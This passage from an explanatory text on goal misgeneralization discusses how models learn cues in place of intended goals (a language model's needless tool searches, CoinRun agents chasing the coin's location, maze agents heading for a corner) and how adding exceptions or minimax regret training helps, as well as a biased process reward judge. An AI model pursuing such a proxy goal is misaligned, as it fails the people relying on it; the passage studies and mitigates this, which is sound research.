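Finer credit might therefore have removed the tool habit at a correlation of 80% or 90%, where uniform credit left it in place. It could also have strengthened the habit, because Yang and colleagues found it only for the tool that their model was learning to use well, and finer credit tends to speed up that learning. Repeating their experiment with the same questions and reward but a finer credit rule would test both possibilities. At a correlation of 100%, there are no exceptions for finer credit to use, so any change in the habit would have to come from faster learning or from how the update affects shared parameters.

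### Breaking the correlation in the data

Changing the training data can favor the intended goal over the cue, which changing the credit cannot do when the two always coincide. The number of exceptions needed varies widely. In CoinRun, making 2% of levels exceptions made a large difference. In the tool experiment, when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions, needless searches fell by about half on DeepMath but hardly at all on the grade-school problems. One likely reason is that an agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward, while a model that searches needlessly often loses none. The CoinRun agents also trained for 200 million steps, while the language model trained for only 30 updates.

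The exceptions need not cover every possibility. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. Adding variation worked less well in mazes, where an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger area helped, but the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

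Exceptions may also work better early in training. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new feature. But most of the second stages didn't penalize the old preference, so the results may understate how well later exceptions could work.

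The same approach can improve the judges that score reasoning steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such judge recognized 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which 73% of the steps are correct, which teaches a judge to approve any step that looks plausible. The researchers trained a judge on pairs of right and wrong steps that follow the same text, so that it had to tell the steps apart by their content. On one benchmark, the share of wrong steps approved fell from 69% to 47%.

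Developers can design training to find rare exceptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) starts from the observation that an agent with the wrong goal can still do almost perfectly on average. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward overall, but it may lose all the reward in those mazes. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns and what the best agent would earn, so training to reduce the largest regret has to concentrate on such mazes. This works only if the training environment can produce them. For a language model, a developer can add a cue to prompts at random or remove it, but only after someone has noticed the cue.
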